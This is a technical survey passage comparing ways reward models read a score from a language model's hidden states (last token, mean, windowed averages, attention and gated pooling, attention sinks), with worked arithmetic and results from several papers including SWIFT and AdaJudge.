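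### A theorem about sensitivity

In *Pool Me Wisely*, Ennadir and colleagues compare pooling rules by bounding how far apart the pooled vectors can be when two inputs differ by at most ε. One transformer block can enlarge the difference by at most a factor K, and pooling multiplies this bound by another factor that depends on the rule.

The factor is the square root of the sum of the squared pooling weights. The mean has n weights of 1/n, so its factor is √(n · 1/n²) = 1/√n. The last-token readout has a single weight of 1, so its factor is 1. A sum has n weights of 1, so its factor is √n.

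| Pooling | Pooling factor | Growth of the full bound for large n |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1/√n | √n |
| Last token | 1 | n |
| Sum | √n | n√n |

The last column differs from the middle one because K contains a term proportional to the length n, which comes from the attention step. For long inputs with the model's other properties fixed, the full bound for the mean therefore rises with length, even though its pooling factor falls. The mean's bound remains √n times smaller than the last token's, but the theorem doesn't show that a mean-pooled model becomes less sensitive as its input grows.

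The results are also upper bounds, so they limit a model's sensitivity without showing how sensitive it actually is. If the last token's vector doesn't depend on the opening paragraph, changes there have no effect on it, whatever the bound. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) uses a different bound that accounts for this. Under this bound, the effect of token i on the last token's vector is at most a constant times i's influence on that position, which can fade quickly over many layers. For the mean, the limit depends instead on token i's average influence over all positions. In the paper's experiments on text embeddings, last-token performance fell sharply as inputs grew longer, while the mean's performance was more stable.

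The mean's factor of 1/√n applies to the worst case, where all the hidden states move in the same direction. If only one hidden state changes by ε, the mean moves by ε/n, which is the dilution in the running example. The theorem therefore overstates the effect of one isolated token.

Ennadir and colleagues use these limits to define a measure of "expressivity", which is the probability that two similar inputs produce outputs further apart than a threshold σ. They want this probability to be low. For a reward model, a high probability is sometimes better, because two proofs that differ in one digit may deserve very different scores.

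The step to probabilities also adds little. The probability is exactly zero if the greatest possible distance is below σ, and if that distance is above σ, the theorem's bound is greater than one, which every probability satisfies.

The proof covers a single block without a causal mask. Ennadir and colleagues extend it to deeper models by multiplying the bounds of the blocks, so the overall bound loosens with each layer. They describe their bounds as necessary but not sufficient for good performance.

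Their experiments are more informative about frozen models. They trained only a linear head and, where the pooling rule had parameters, those as well. These are the results for Llama3-8B:

| Task | Last token | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity (rank correlation) | 0.017 | 0.624 |
| Banking queries (accuracy) | 45.1% | 87.6% |
| Tweets (accuracy) | 60.4% | 67.3% |
| Choosing a story's ending (F1 score) | 0.678 | 0.734 |
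| Predicting the next token (top-10 accuracy) | 90.6% | 56.0% |

The last token did better only on the task for which the model's original training had prepared it. A reward model trained in full can learn to gather evidence at its last token, so these gaps probably overstate the mean's advantage in such a model. Which rule works better can also depend on the model and task. *M3DR* (2025) compared both rules in a document-retrieval model built on Google's Gemma 3, which has a causal mask. The last token scored 49.3 on a standard measure of ranking quality, and the mean scored 35.9.

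Ennadir and colleagues also varied the maximum input length on the story-ending task with a frozen Mistral-7B. At 16 tokens, the mean scored 0.503 and the last token 0.454. The two were level at 64 tokens, and at 128 the last token scored 0.781 and the mean 0.771. This shift could be an early sign of dilution, but the shorter limits also cut texts off, leaving the last token mid-sentence. Even 128 tokens is short for a chatbot's answer.

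### Averaging generated tokens

*The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* gives the most direct evidence that useful information can be spread over a response. Sophie Wang, Phillip Isola and Brian Cheung asked a frozen Qwen3-14B to imagine the scenes described by 1,024 image captions, generating 128 tokens for each. They pooled the hidden states of each generation into one vector, then tested whether captions with similar vectors belonged to images that were similar according to a separate vision model.

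The main measure, kernel alignment, compares the two sets of similarities. It is 1 when the sets agree perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated.

| Pooling over the generated tokens | Alignment |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.411 |
| Max pooling | 0.351 |
| Attention-derived weights | 0.293 |
| Best single position | 0.291 |

The mean did much better than the best single position, even though the researchers favored that position by choosing it for its alignment. In a retrieval test, they ranked the other captions by similarity and recorded the rank of the first one whose image was among the ten closest. The median rank was 7 for the mean and 39 for the last generated token.

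Averaging can raise a score merely by smoothing out noise. To test for this, they shuffled the images so that the captions no longer matched them, and the mean's advantage disappeared. They also averaged the first, middle and final thirds of each generation separately. A mixture of the three had higher alignment than any one third, which suggests that different parts of the text hold complementary information.

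Averaging over the caption's own tokens gave an alignment of only 0.184, no better than the best single tokens near the end of the prompt. The continuation adds tokens after the whole caption, in which the model recalls and describes the scene. Generation itself does not explain the difference, since a model with a causal mask computes the same hidden states whether it writes a text or reads it.

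The evidence for averaging is weaker when a model reads another model's text, as reward models usually do. When Qwen3-14B read text by OLMo3-7B, alignment rose and then fell as the average included more tokens. The researchers suspect that later passages contradicted facts Qwen3 had learned. One passage placed Dublin's Poolbeg power station in Canada. If they are right, false statements change the hidden states that follow them, and a trained reward head could use that change. With the roles reversed, OLMo3's alignment was higher for Qwen3's text than for its own.

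The comparison also puts the last token at a disadvantage. Generation stopped after 128 tokens, often in the middle of a thought, so the last token was rarely a natural end. The model also hadn't been trained to summarize the text at that token. Most importantly, the study measures whether a vector captures what a text is about, which affects nearly every sentence, whereas a wrong digit may affect only one. Mixing gave the same benefit on mathematics and science questions, but there the researchers measured similarity to reference solutions, not whether the answers were correct.

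### Averaging only the last few tokens

A compromise is to average over the last k tokens. Each of them can attend to most of the response, and each has a weight of 1/k regardless of the response's length. In the running example, an error inside a 10-token window gives a margin of 1.1, and one inside a 50-token window gives 0.22. An error before the window affects the score only if attention carries information about it forward, as with the last-token readout.

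Averaging over a window also makes the exact end position less important. If the code sets the end position one token too early, a 10-token average still includes nine of the ten correct hidden states, while a last-token readout uses the wrong one.

Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, use windows in a probe that supports reinforcement learning. The probe predicts how often the language model will solve a given problem, which gives training a baseline to subtract from each reward. It takes the average hidden state over the last few prompt tokens, another average over the last few reasoning tokens, and measures of the model's uncertainty about the next token. On Qwen3-4B, they compared three window lengths:

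| Window | Mean absolute error | Correlation with actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 0.127 | 0.822 |
| 10 tokens | 0.124 | 0.834 |
| 15 tokens | 0.124 | 0.833 |

The window's length hardly matters within this range. The comparison doesn't include a single token or the whole response, so it doesn't show that a window works better than either. Choi and colleagues train the probe on the success of other responses to the same prompt, so it estimates how hard the problem is for the model, not the reward for the response it reads.

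*IntelliAsk* (Sharma, Vats and colleagues, 2026) is closer to reward modeling. It scores the questions that peer reviewers ask about research papers. Its reward model averages the hidden states of a 20-billion-parameter language model over the last 50 output tokens. Separate heads, each a small transformer, then predict whether a question shows effort, cites evidence and engages with the paper's content. The table gives the average accuracy over these three criteria.

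| Pooling | Frozen language model | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 70% |
| Last 50 tokens | 72% | 73% |
| Last 128 tokens | 71% | 72% |

With simpler heads, the 50-token window raised accuracy by three or four percentage points. The consistent direction is encouraging, but the differences are small for the amount of data. Sharma and colleagues had human ratings for only 572 pairs of questions and papers. If they held out a fifth of these for testing, three points would be three or four questions per criterion. The one-point drop from 50 to 128 tokens is too small to show that the longer window diluted the evidence.

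## Weighting tokens by learned attention

An attention readout learns how much weight to give each token, whereas the last-token and mean readouts fix the weights in advance. In principle, it can put most of the weight on a single wrong digit, wherever the digit appears. Whether it does depends on whether the digit's hidden state differs from those of the other tokens, and on how many other tokens share the weight.

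### Computing the weights

The simplest version adds one learned vector u, called the query, which has as many entries as a hidden state. It computes the reward in three steps:

s_t = u · h_t

a_t = e^(s_t) / (e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_T))

r = w · (a_1 h_1 + … + a_T h_T) + b

Attention pooling first gives each token a number called a logit. A softmax then turns the logits into positive weights that sum to one, and a linear head computes the reward from the weighted average of the hidden states. For example, three tokens with logits of 0, 0 and 2 get weights of 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79. If the linear head would score the tokens 1, 1 and −10 individually, the reward is −7.66, compared with −2.67 under mean pooling.

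Many implementations also multiply the hidden states by key and value matrices, as a transformer layer does. With one fixed query and a linear head, these matrices don't expand what the readout can compute, because u and w can absorb them. The readout therefore computes two linear scores for each token, which determine its attention weight and rate how good it is. For hidden states of 4,096 numbers, this takes 8,193 parameters.

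The effect of a logit on the reward is

∂r/∂s_t = a_t (r_t − r)

where r_t is the token's own score. Suppose the flawed response in the running example has 100 tokens and training starts from equal weights. The response's reward is 0.89, so the derivative is −0.109 for the wrong token and 0.0011 for each of the others. Because this is the rejected response, the Bradley–Terry loss pushes its reward down, which raises the wrong token's logit 99 times as strongly as it lowers any other. A plain average has no weights to adjust in this way.

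However, a token with little weight gets little training signal because of the factor a_t. At 10,000 tokens, the derivative for the wrong token starts at about −0.0011. The query also learns nothing from an error that the head still scores the same as the rest of the response, because r_t − r is then zero.

### Differences from attention inside the transformer

Inside the transformer, each token's vector produces its own query, so what a token attends to depends on the text, and every layer repeats the process. The readout usually applies attention only once, with one fixed query u for all responses, so u must pick out the important tokens in texts as different as a poem and a proof.

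Because of the causal mask, a token's logit can't depend on later tokens. If a response contains a mistake and a later correction, the correction can't change the mistake's logit. It can only reduce the mistake's share of the weight by having a high logit itself.

The attention readout also differs from the method of Chan and colleagues, which uses a reward model's existing attention weights to divide up a reward already computed at the last token. In the readout, the weights help determine the reward itself, and training adjusts them to reduce the loss.

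A readout can have several queries, each with its own softmax and weighted average. One query might respond to arithmetic and another to tone. *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (2026) uses this design in a reward model for reasoning. A learned matrix gives every token one logit per "concept", and a softmax over the tokens gives the weights for averaging their states into one vector per concept. Before pooling, the model combines each token's hidden state with an average of other tokens' states, weighted by the transformer's own attention. Other designs, such as *AdaJudge*, combine a learned-softmax branch with simpler pooling rules.

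### Independent gates

A gated readout replaces the softmax with a separate gate for each token:

g_t = σ(u · h_t + c)

r = (g_1 r_1 + … + g_T r_T) / (g_1 + … + g_T)

Each gate is between 0 and 1 and doesn't depend on the other tokens' logits. Dividing each gate by the sum of the gates gives weights that sum to one.

The constant c changes the weights here, although it would cancel in a softmax. If all the gate logits are strongly negative, σ(s) is close to e^s and the weights are nearly those of a softmax. If they are all strongly positive, every gate is close to 1 and the readout is nearly a plain average. Training can produce weights anywhere between these two cases.

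### The mean and the maximum as limits

When the query u is zero, all logits are equal and a softmax readout gives the mean of the token scores. As u is scaled up, nearly all the weight goes to the token with the highest logit. The reward then approaches the maximum token score if u points in the same direction as w, and the minimum if it points in the opposite direction.

The table shows the second case for the running example with 100 tokens and u = −βw.

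| β | Weight on the wrong token | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 0.14 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 7.83 |
| 1 | 0.998 | 10.98 |

If u were +0.5w instead, the wrong token's weight would be about 0.00004 and the margin would be less than 0.001. Learned attention can therefore reduce an error's effect on the reward more than a plain average would.

In *Robust Noise Attenuation via Adaptive Pooling of Transformer Outputs*, Brothers (2025) proves that average and max pooling are special cases of attention pooling. However, a single set of attention weights reproduces coordinate-by-coordinate max pooling only when one token has the largest value in every coordinate.

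### Dilution under softmax

Suppose one token has logit a and the other T − 1 tokens have logit 0. Its weight is

e^a / (e^a + T − 1)

The table shows what happens as the response grows, with the margins taken from the running example.

| Tokens | Weight when a = 5 | Margin | Margin with a plain average | Logit needed for a weight of one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 6.6 | 0.11 | 4.6 |
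| 1,000 | 0.13 | 1.4 | 0.011 | 6.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 0.16 | 0.0011 | 9.2 |

Since e^5 is about 148, the weight falls to one half at about 150 tokens. In much longer responses it shrinks almost in proportion to 1/T, as the mean's weight does, but stays up to 148 times larger. To keep the weight at one half, a must equal ln(T − 1), which rises by about 2.3 with each tenfold increase in length.

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves in general that if the logits stay within fixed bounds, every token's weight falls in proportion to 1/n as the number of tokens n grows. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to irrelevant tokens whose logits vary at random, which worsens dilution because the exponential enlarges high logits more than it reduces low ones. If the irrelevant tokens' logits follow a normal distribution with mean 0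 and standard deviation 1, their exponentials average 1.65 instead of 1, and the relevant token's weight at 100 tokens falls from 0.60 to about 0.48.

For any fixed length, training can compensate by making the query larger. *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (2025) studies a prediction task in which one token in the sequence holds all the useful information. With the best possible parameters, softmax attention makes no error at any length, while linear attention, which drops the exponential, does barely better on long sequences than a predictor that ignores its input. This shows what softmax attention can represent, but a reward model trained on preference pairs may not learn to weight tokens that well.

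Responses much longer than those in training are a bigger problem, because the query is fixed once training ends. Suppose training on 500-token responses produces a logit gap of 6.2 between one token and the rest, just enough to give that token a weight of about one half. In a 10,000-token response, the same gap gives it a weight of about 0.05.

Dilution is milder when an error affects many hidden states. If k of a response's T tokens have logit a and the rest have logit 0, the k tokens have a combined weight of k·e^a / (k·e^a + T − k). Ten tokens with a logit of 5 would have 13% of the weight in a 10,000-token response, compared with 1.5% for one. If k grows in proportion to T, the combined weight stays the same.

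A small weight on the relevant token also does less harm if the other tokens add nothing to the pooled vector. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) points out that a layer can remove the irrelevant tokens' values before averaging, and that a later normalization step can restore the size of what remains. A reward readout would need a normalization step between pooling and the head, and the irrelevant tokens would have to cancel out. That cancellation seems unlikely, because ordinary tokens carry plenty of other information.

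Another option is to replace the softmax. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) analyzes α-entmax, a family of functions that give exactly zero weight to tokens whose logits are far enough below the highest. With α = 2, if one important token's logit is 1 above the others and the others are all equal, that token gets all the weight at any sequence length. During training, however, a token with zero weight gets no gradient through its logit, so an important token that starts below the threshold may stay there.

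Gates have their own version of the problem. If the important token's gate is g and every other gate is ε, its weight is

g / (g + (T − 1)ε)

If one important token has a gate logit of 5 and every other token has a logit of 0, their gates are 0.993 and 0.5. After normalization, the important token's weight is only 0.02 in a sequence of 100 tokens and 0.0002 in one of 10,000. A softmax over the same logits gives it weights of 0.60 and 0.015. The gates match those weights if the other tokens' logits are −5 instead of 0.

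Because no gate can exceed 1, raising the important token's logit soon stops helping, and the readout must also learn to lower the gates on the other tokens. For the important token to keep half the weight, the other gates can't average more than 1/(T − 1), which corresponds to a logit of about −4.6 at 100 tokens and −9.2 at 10,000.

### Pooling when most inputs are noise

Brothers studies pooling when only some of the input vectors are relevant. He calls the k relevant vectors signal and the rest noise, and measures how far the pooled vector lies from the signal vectors on average. The best weights are 1/k for each signal vector and zero for each noise vector. Average pooling gives the same pooled vector only if there is no noise or if the noise has the same average as the signal.

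The central theorem bounds how far attention weights can be from the best ones. If there is one signal vector among N, and its logit is at least M above every other, the theorem guarantees it a weight of at least e^M / (e^M + N − 1), the same formula as in the previous section. The theorem covers any ratio of signal to noise, but the guarantee is useful only if M is large enough for N.

In the first experiment, a small transformer received 128 points and had to predict the center of the k points nearest to a marked point. When between 3% and 25% of the points were relevant, attention pooling had about a tenth of the error of the other methods. Average pooling came closer to attention pooling's accuracy when at least half the points were relevant. In a pursuit game with irrelevant obstacles, adding more obstacles cut the final reward by 77% with average pooling and by 51% with attention pooling.

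These experiments gave attention pooling an advantage that a reward model usually lacks. The query was the transformer's output for an input known to be relevant, such as the player's own position in a game. Brothers argues that a fixed learned query is fragile because it can't adapt when the signal and noise change from one input to the next. The image-classification results show how much the query matters. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small images, the accuracies were:

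| Pooling | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Learned class token | 55.6% |
| Attention, query from a corner of the image | 57.1% |
| Average | 59.6% |
| Maximum | 60.6% |
| Attention, query from the center | 61.2% |
| Attention, average of all patches as query | 61.2% |

Attention with a poor query did worse than a plain average. If a reward model takes its query from the input, the natural choice is the last token's hidden state, which already reflects the prompt and the whole response. Using it would be roughly equivalent to adding one more attention step at the last token.

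None of these tasks involves language. Brothers also deliberately kept the hidden states small in the games, after finding that the choice of pooling matters less when they are larger. Language models have hidden states with thousands of entries, so the differences between pooling rules could be much smaller there.

### SWIFT, a gated reward model

Guo and colleagues tested a gated readout on language with a reward model called SWIFT. It reads the hidden states that a language model produced while writing an answer, so no second model has to read the text. For Llama-3.1-8B, the joined states from all layers contain about 135,000 numbers per token. The gate and the score each need one weight per number, so the reward model has about 270,000 parameters.

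For each task, Guo and colleagues trained on 6,000 problems with eight attempted solutions per problem, each up to 1,024 tokens long. Each solution was labeled by whether its final answer was correct, and the loss was binary cross-entropy, which treats each solution separately. They also tried four other losses on competition mathematics. One of these, computed on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions and with the same form as the Bradley–Terry loss, gave an average accuracy of 57.0%, compared with 57.5% for cross-entropy. The weakest gave 54.4%.

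The table gives best-of-N accuracy on five of the six tasks, averaged over three generating models and over 4, 16 and 64 attempts. The baselines were six public reward models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and a version of one of them, Eurus, that Guo and colleagues fine-tuned on SWIFT's training data.

| Task | SWIFT | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 57.5% | 52.9% (Skywork) |
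| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 89.0% | 88.4% (fine-tuned Eurus) |
| Multiple-choice algebra (AQuA-RAT) | 72.8% | 70.2% (Skywork) |
| Code comprehension (Imbue) | 71.7% | 63.7% (fine-tuned Eurus) |
| Choosing a continuation (HellaSwag) | 80.8% | 77.8% (fine-tuned Eurus) |

For Llama-3.1-8B on competition mathematics, choosing among 64 attempts with SWIFT gave an accuracy of 62.6%, compared with Skywork's 53.4%.

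This comparison is weak evidence about gating, because SWIFT has two other advantages. It reads the generating model's own states, and it was trained separately for every task and generating model. All six public baselines were trained on reasoning and code data, and four of them on MATH and GSM8K, but Guo and colleagues used each one unchanged for every task and generating model. The Eurus model fine-tuned on SWIFT's training data scored only 51.1% on competition mathematics, which suggests that the data alone doesn't explain SWIFT's lead. But Eurus reads text rather than hidden states, and the fine-tuning updated only a small set of added parameters.

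In *HSRM*, Li and Zhu (2026) trained small reward models to choose among eight answers from Qwen3-1.7B to grade-school mathematics problems. A model that read only the final hidden state reached 86.1% accuracy, and one that read the states at the end of every reasoning step reached 86.3%. A text-only model of similar size reached 82.2%. These results suggest that most of the gain came from access to the generator's states rather than from reading more of them, although the text-only model was at a disadvantage because it had to learn language from scratch.

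An ablation isolates the gate's effect better. Without the gate, SWIFT's formula reduces to a plain average of token scores. Removing it lowered average accuracy on competition mathematics from 57.5% to 54.8%. Accuracy fell in all nine combinations of generating model and number of attempts, by 1.2 to 5.0 points. The smallest drop is only six of the 500 test problems, and all nine results share the same problems, but the consistent direction makes a real benefit likely.

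Most of the gain still came from the plain average. A single attempt solved 45.7% of the problems on average. Choosing among attempts with ungated scores added 9.1 points, and the gate added another 2.7. SWIFT was ahead of Skywork even without the gate. Guo and colleagues did not test a last-token version.

In nine scored examples, the largest contributions to the reward (gate times token score) came from numbers, mathematical symbols, words such as "answer" and "boxed", and the end token. Most other tokens contributed almost nothing. In one problem, a download has to restart from the beginning after an interruption, but the answer assumes that it resumes. The word "remaining", where the mistake first appears, contributed −1.72, while the wrong total contributed −10.55 and the end token −18.69.

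The gate had therefore learned to put heavy weight on the end of the response, where the hidden states can reflect everything before them. SWIFT gave the wrong answer a low reward without putting much weight on the tokens where the reasoning went wrong. In these examples, it behaved partly like a last-token readout that also gives weight to the stated answer.

In *LatentSift*, Han, Jin and colleagues (2026) apply SWIFT's gated average to software agents, whose work on one task often runs to tens of thousands of tokens. They average the hidden states within each segment (a stretch of reasoning or a function call), then compute one gate and one score per segment. The weight is then split among far fewer items, but a single wrong token is diluted within its segment. Their filter combines the result with a comparison to past successes and failures. When it discarded half of 16 attempts, it kept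 a correct one in 97.7% of solvable tasks, compared with 93.2% for random choice. They did not test the filter without the gate, so how much the gate contributed to this gain is unknown.

### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token, usually one of the first, that receives a large share of the weight without carrying useful content. A common explanation is that softmax weights must sum to one, so a query that matches nothing in the text still has to distribute all its weight. The weights from normalized gates also sum to one, even when every gate is nearly closed.

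Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, measured attention sinks while looking for token weights to use in DPO. They had a language model name the better of two responses with a single token, and took the last layer's attention from that token to the responses. They averaged this attention over the heads and over both orders of the responses, then rescaled it to sum to one within each response. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the first token of a response got 8.25% of the weight, the second 2.11% and the third 1.55%. With equal weights, each token in a response of average length would get about 0.28%.

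The first tokens mostly came from stock opening phrases, so Huang, Li and colleagues reset the first token's weight to an equal share and scaled up the other weights. After this change, the tokens with the highest average weights included "Yes", "No", "False" and the beginnings of negations such as "doesn't". They then trained one model with the corrected weights and another with the sink left in place.

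| Benchmark | Sink corrected | Sink left in place |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, win rate adjusted for length | 60.77% | 61.14% |
| AlpacaEval, raw win rate | 58.29% | 57.27% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 7.19 | 6.93 |
| Arena-Hard, win rate | 52.06% | 51.64% |

Huang, Li and colleagues describe the version with the sink as worse on all benchmarks, but its length-adjusted win rate is slightly higher. The differences are small, and the test covers only one model. Ordinary DPO, which weights all tokens equally, had a length-adjusted win rate of 49.02%, so the token weights changed this rate far more than the sink did.

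A calculation suggests that a sink of this size would also do limited harm in a reward readout. If two responses share an opening token and it has the same weight in both, the token cancels out of the margin, as it does with the mean, and only scales down the contribution of the other tokens. A sink with 8.25% of the weight would therefore reduce the margin by 8.25%, and one with 90% would reduce it by 90%.

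The Bradley–Terry loss only sometimes discourages such a sink. The gradient lowers the shared token's logit when the reward model ranks a pair correctly, because a larger margin reduces the loss, but raises the logit when the ranking is wrong, because moving weight to the shared token brings the two scores closer together. A sink can therefore survive training because it limits the loss on misranked pairs, especially those that are hard for the model to rank.

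A response mask removes any attention sinks in the prompt, such as the first token of the sequence, which drew 33% of the attention in measurements by Dou and colleagues. It doesn't remove a sink at the first token of the response.

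## Side-by-side comparisons of the readouts

The most direct way to compare readouts is to train several reward models that differ only in how they turn hidden states into a score. Experiments close to this design have produced conflicting results. In some, the last token clearly beats the mean, while in others the two perform almost equally or the better one depends on the base model.

### Four readouts on LLaMA-7B

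Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Everyone Deserves a Reward*, ran an early comparison of four readouts on LLaMA-7B: the last ordinary token, the end-of-sequence token after it, the average of all hidden states, and max pooling. They fine-tuned the model with a linear head on about 91,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, in one pass of roughly 1,400 updates.

In Cheng and colleagues' comparison, reading from the last ordinary token gave the highest test accuracy throughout training, and max pooling gave the lowest. They published these results only as curves, so the exact gaps are unknown. In their main experiments, which used the last token, accuracy reached 73.0% on pairs about helpfulness and 72.5% on those about harmlessness.

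Reading the reward from the end token worked clearly worse than reading it from the token just before, even though the end token can attend to the same text. Cheng and colleagues suggest that LLaMA's original training included no end tokens, and that their preference dataset was too small to make up for this. If they are right, the gap should shrink in a model with more training on end tokens.

Mean pooling was at a disadvantage because it included the prompt's hidden states in the average, which dilutes the difference between the replies. In HH-RLHF, the prompt can be a whole conversation.

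Another result in the same study is a reason not to trust small gaps between readouts. Moving the padding from the right to the left clearly lowered accuracy on two test sets from other sources. Cheng and colleagues' explanation, that right padding is closer to how LLaMA was trained, seems less likely than a coding error or chance variation between training runs, because padding should make almost no difference if the code masks it and finds the correct token. Such an error or variation could also have affected the comparison of readouts.

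### Choosing safe answers with a frozen model

Deng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model*, found a much larger gap. Their reward model has a probe, a linear classifier, on each layer of Llama-2-7B and a softmax gate that combines the probes' outputs into one reward. They trained it on PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of human preferences about safety, then used it for best-of-N sampling on four sets of prompts that tend to provoke harmful answers.

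The percentages below are toxicity rates, the share of answers that a separate safety classifier judged unsafe, so lower is better. Two classifiers, Llama Guard 2 and MD-Judge, rated every answer.

| Prompts and classifier | No selection | Last token | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic red-team prompts, Llama Guard 2 | 32.5% | 18.7% | 31.6% |
| Anthropic red-team prompts, MD-Judge | 56.6% | 35.7% | 59.0% |
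| Do-Not-Answer, Llama Guard 2 | 31.9% | 22.1% | 21.5% |
| Do-Not-Answer, MD-Judge | 22.2% | 13.4% | 16.7% |
| Salad-Bench, Llama Guard 2 | 35.2% | 17.7% | 43.4% |
| Salad-Bench, MD-Judge | 68.3% | 43.4% | 77.3% |
| Real-Toxic-Prompt, Llama Guard 2 | 16.4% | 9.5% | 13.2% |
| Real-Toxic-Prompt, MD-Judge | 65.9% | 42.3% | 53.5% |

Choosing with the last token lowered the average toxicity rate over the eight rows from 41.1% to 25.4%, while choosing with mean pooling lowered it only to 39.5%.

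Deng and colleagues suspect that averaging brings in too much irrelevant information. That could make the selection no better than chance, but on Salad-Bench the mean did worse than no selection, so the score must have favored some property that is more common in unsafe answers. That property may be length, because they noticed in sample outputs that unsafe answers tended to be longer. If their average included the prompt, the reward could depend directly on length.

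The result also shows that the mean isn't always better when the language model is frozen. In Ennadir and colleagues' experiments, the mean beat the last token on most tasks with a frozen model, often by a wide margin. The language model was frozen here too, but the last token won seven of the eight comparisons.

### Two comparisons with small gaps

*You Only Judge Once* scores several responses in a single pass. It joins the prompt and all the responses into one sequence, with a special separator token between responses, and reads one vector for each response. Each response can therefore attend to the ones before it. The loss is a cross-entropy over the responses' scores, which is the same as the Bradley–Terry loss when there are two responses.

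One study compared five ways of getting a response's vector, using Molmo2-4B, a model that also processes images and video. It trained small added matrices (a method called LoRA) on about 73,000 examples and measured average accuracy over six benchmarks.

| Vector for each response | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Last token | 64.8% |
| Mean | 64.6% |
| First and last token, joined | 63.4% |
| First token plus last token | 63.3% |
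| First token minus last token | 62.7% |

A gap of 0.2 points in a six-benchmark average equals 1.2 points on one benchmark, or about three of the 240 questions in the study's own image benchmark. Changing the reward head's activation function from SiLU to ReLU lowered the average by 0.8 points, four times that gap. Adding the first token's vector didn't help, as expected, because the causal mask prevents that token from attending to the rest of the response.

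A text classifier must also reduce many hidden states to one vector. Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B to classify patents, again using LoRA. They repeated each training run with four random seeds, which none of the reward-model comparisons reports doing. Each patent has one of five labels in one dataset and can have several of fourteen in the other. The scores are micro-F1, which combines missed and false labels over all categories and equals accuracy when each text has one label.

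| Pooling | One label | Several labels |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0.853 ± 0.011 | 0.866 ± 0.005 |
| Mean | 0.864 ± 0.006 | 0.851 ± 0.010 |
| Maximum | 0.834 ± 0.010 | 0.840 ± 0.007 |
| Learned token before the text | 0.301 ± 0.019 | 0.000 ± 0.000 |

Mean pooling was slightly ahead on one dataset, by four or five of the 400 test patents, and last-token pooling was slightly ahead on the other. Max pooling came third on both, though its average leaves out one run that failed.

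Yousefiramandi and Cooney attribute the collapse of the learned token to too little training. The causal mask is a better explanation. A token placed before the text can't attend to any of it, so its hidden state is the same for every patent, and more training wouldn't change that.

The seeds also don't capture all the variation. On the second dataset, the same last-token setup scored 0.785 in one training run and 0.858 in another, a difference about five times as large as the gap between last-token and mean pooling.

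### How AdaJudge combines three readouts

*AdaJudge* contains the most detailed comparison of readouts in text reward models. Its own design adds two components to an ordinary language model.

The first is a short stack of refinement blocks, which are extra transformer layers after the final layer. Phi-3.5-mini gets two of them, and Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B get three. The reason for adding them is that the original hidden states are suited to predicting the next token and may not separate good responses from bad ones well. A gate reads the average of the original hidden states and gives each block a weight, and the weights sum to one. If H_k is the set of hidden states after block k, the refined states are

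H = α_1 H_1 + … + α_K H_K

so the gate can rely more on the early blocks for some inputs and on the later ones for others.

The second component reads the refined states in three ways. One branch takes the last response token, another averages the response tokens, and the third takes a softmax-weighted average over all tokens, including the prompt's. Each branch has its own reward head, which is a small network. A router then receives the three vectors, along with an average over the prompt tokens, and produces three weights that sum to one. The reward is

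r = π_L s_L + π_M s_M + π_A s_A

where s_L, s_M and s_A are the scores from the last-token, mean and attention branches, and the π's are the router's weights.

The loss is a variant of the Bradley–Terry loss. For each pair, it multiplies the usual −log p by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability that the model gives to the preferred response. This reduces the influence of pairs that the model already ranks correctly and confidently. Pairs where annotators expressed a stronger preference count for more. Another term penalizes the router if it puts nearly all its weight on one branch.

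All the models, including the baselines, were trained on about 40,500 pairs from HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences covering many tasks and languages. The baselines used the same base models and loss, with either a last-token or a mean readout.

### Results on RM-Bench and JudgeBench

RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can distinguish good content from attractive presentation. Each of its roughly 1,330 prompts comes with three correct and three incorrect responses. Each set of three has one concise response, one detailed response, and one detailed response with formatting. Pairing every correct response with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The correct response has the plainer style in the three hard comparisons and the more elaborate style in the three easy ones. In the other three, the styles match. The prompts cover chat, math, code and safety.

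JudgeBench pairs an objectively correct answer with an incorrect one on questions of knowledge, reasoning, math and coding. The comparison uses its 350 pairs of answers from GPT-4o.

| Base model | Readout | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard only | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | Last token | 58.0% | 34.7% | 55.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Mean | 54.7% | 29.4% | 55.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | AdaJudge | 59.8% | 21.1% | 59.4% |
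| Qwen3-4B | Last token | 67.6% | 35.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | Mean | 69.4% | 41.4% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | AdaJudge | 70.8% | 43.7% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Last token | 67.3% | 34.8% | 63.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Mean | 67.3% | 43.6% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | AdaJudge | 71.1% | 43.0% | 66.0% |

AdaJudge had the highest overall score on both benchmarks with every base model. Neither the last token nor the mean was consistently better than the other. On RM-Bench, the last token led by 3.3 points with Phi-3.5-mini, the mean led by 1.8 points with Qwen3-4B, and the two tied with Qwen3-8B. On JudgeBench, the mean led with every model, but by at most 1.7 points.

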